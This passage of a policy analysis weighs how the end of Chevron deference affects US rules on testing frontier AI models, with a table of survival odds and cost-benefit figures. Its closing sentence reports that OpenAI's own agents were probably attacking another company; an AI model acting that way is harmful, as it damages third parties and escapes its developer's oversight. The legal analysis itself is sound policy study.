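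The June order lasted 18 days, so any damage was limited. A notice-and-comment rule is harder to undo, because the agency usually needs another rulemaking to repeal it. Companies that have already paid for the required tests may also want to keep a bad rule if it burdens new competitors. This favours short emergency orders over permanent rules when officials are unsure of the danger. A proposal in War on the Rocks would require an independently validated finding before the government could order restrictions on a model, and the order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

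### A rough calculation

Suppose an agency wants to make developers test frontier models, needs two years to write the rule, and cares about the next five years. If we assume for simplicity that the court decides as soon as the rule is finished, a rule that survives gives three years of protection. The first two percentages below come from court decisions under Chevron and since *Loper Bright*. The 89% is the share of cases agencies won when a court found that Congress had granted them discretion.

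| Route | Chance that the rule survives | Years in force if it does | Expected years of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older statute, under Chevron | 77% | 3 | 2.3 |
| Older statute, since *Loper Bright* | 57% | 3 | 1.7 |
| Older statute, since *Loper Bright*, with a rule written in one year | 57% | 4 | 2.3 |
| New statute with express delegation, passed now | 89% | 3 | 2.7 |
| The same statute, passed after two years | 89% | 1 | 0.9 |
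| Older statute that hardly fits | 10% (assumed) | 3 | 0.3 |

On these figures, the loss of Chevron reduces protection by about seven months, and the agency could make up for it by writing the rule a year faster. A new statute gives the most protection if Congress passes it now. If Congress takes more than about 13 months, the agency does better by relying on an older statute that plausibly covers the rule. But if the older statute hardly covers the rule, the new one is worth waiting more than two and a half years for. The agency could also start with the older statute while Congress debates.

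The percentages do not show the effect of deference, because judges had some choice over when to apply Chevron or find a grant of discretion, and the 77% and 57% figures come from different courts and periods. The 89% figure is based on only 18 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from two-thirds to 97%.

Whether more protection is good depends on the rules. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. A sound rule that halves that chance prevents an expected $5 billion in losses a year. If it costs developers $1 billion a year, the net benefit is $4 billion a year. A mistaken rule that costs the same and prevents nothing is a net loss of $1 billion a year.

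Of every hundred rules, courts would uphold 77 under Chevron and 57 without it, so the choice of regime affects 20. If a sound rule brings $4 billion in benefits and a mistaken one does $1 billion of harm, deference is worth having when more than a fifth of those 20 rules are sound. But if a mistaken rule also stops useful safety research and raises the yearly chance of catastrophe to 1.3%, it does $4 billion of harm, and at least half of the 20 must be sound for deference to be worth having.

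The larger the catastrophe people expect, the more mistaken rules they should accept. Which rules the courts remove also matters. Judges who look for a statute's best meaning decide whether a rule is lawful, not whether it is wise, so there is no strong reason to expect the 20 lost rules to be worse than the others. Supporters of *Loper Bright* can answer that an agency should not impose even a wise rule without authority from Congress. The calculation leaves out that principle and assumes that society could eventually recover from a catastrophe.

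### When the statute matters more than deference

Whether a statute exists matters most for the strongest measures, such as stopping a training run or requiring a licence. No current law clearly gives an agency the power to do either, and judicial deference cannot create that power. Where an agency does have power, the statute's wording can make the deference rule almost irrelevant. The Commerce Department could collect reports because section 705 gives wide discretion, and it could act against Anthropic within hours because Congress had exempted export controls from the usual procedures.

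The deference rule matters more once a suitable statute exists but leaves an important term open to interpretation, as the FRONTIER Act would with "loss of control". Under Chevron, a court would probably have let the department count even brief lapses in control, so developers would have had to report many near misses. A court today could decide that the phrase covers only lasting loss of control, and officials would hear about fewer events that might warn them of a catastrophe.

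Some problems would remain under either rule. Mark and Scher expect that a court that treated an approval scheme for frontier models as a restraint on speech would require clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and would put the burden of proof on the government. A statute without these features could fail no matter how much discretion it gave the agency. Even a well-drafted emergency power would not have protected anyone between 11 and 20 July, because OpenAI had not yet found that its own agents were probably attacking another company.
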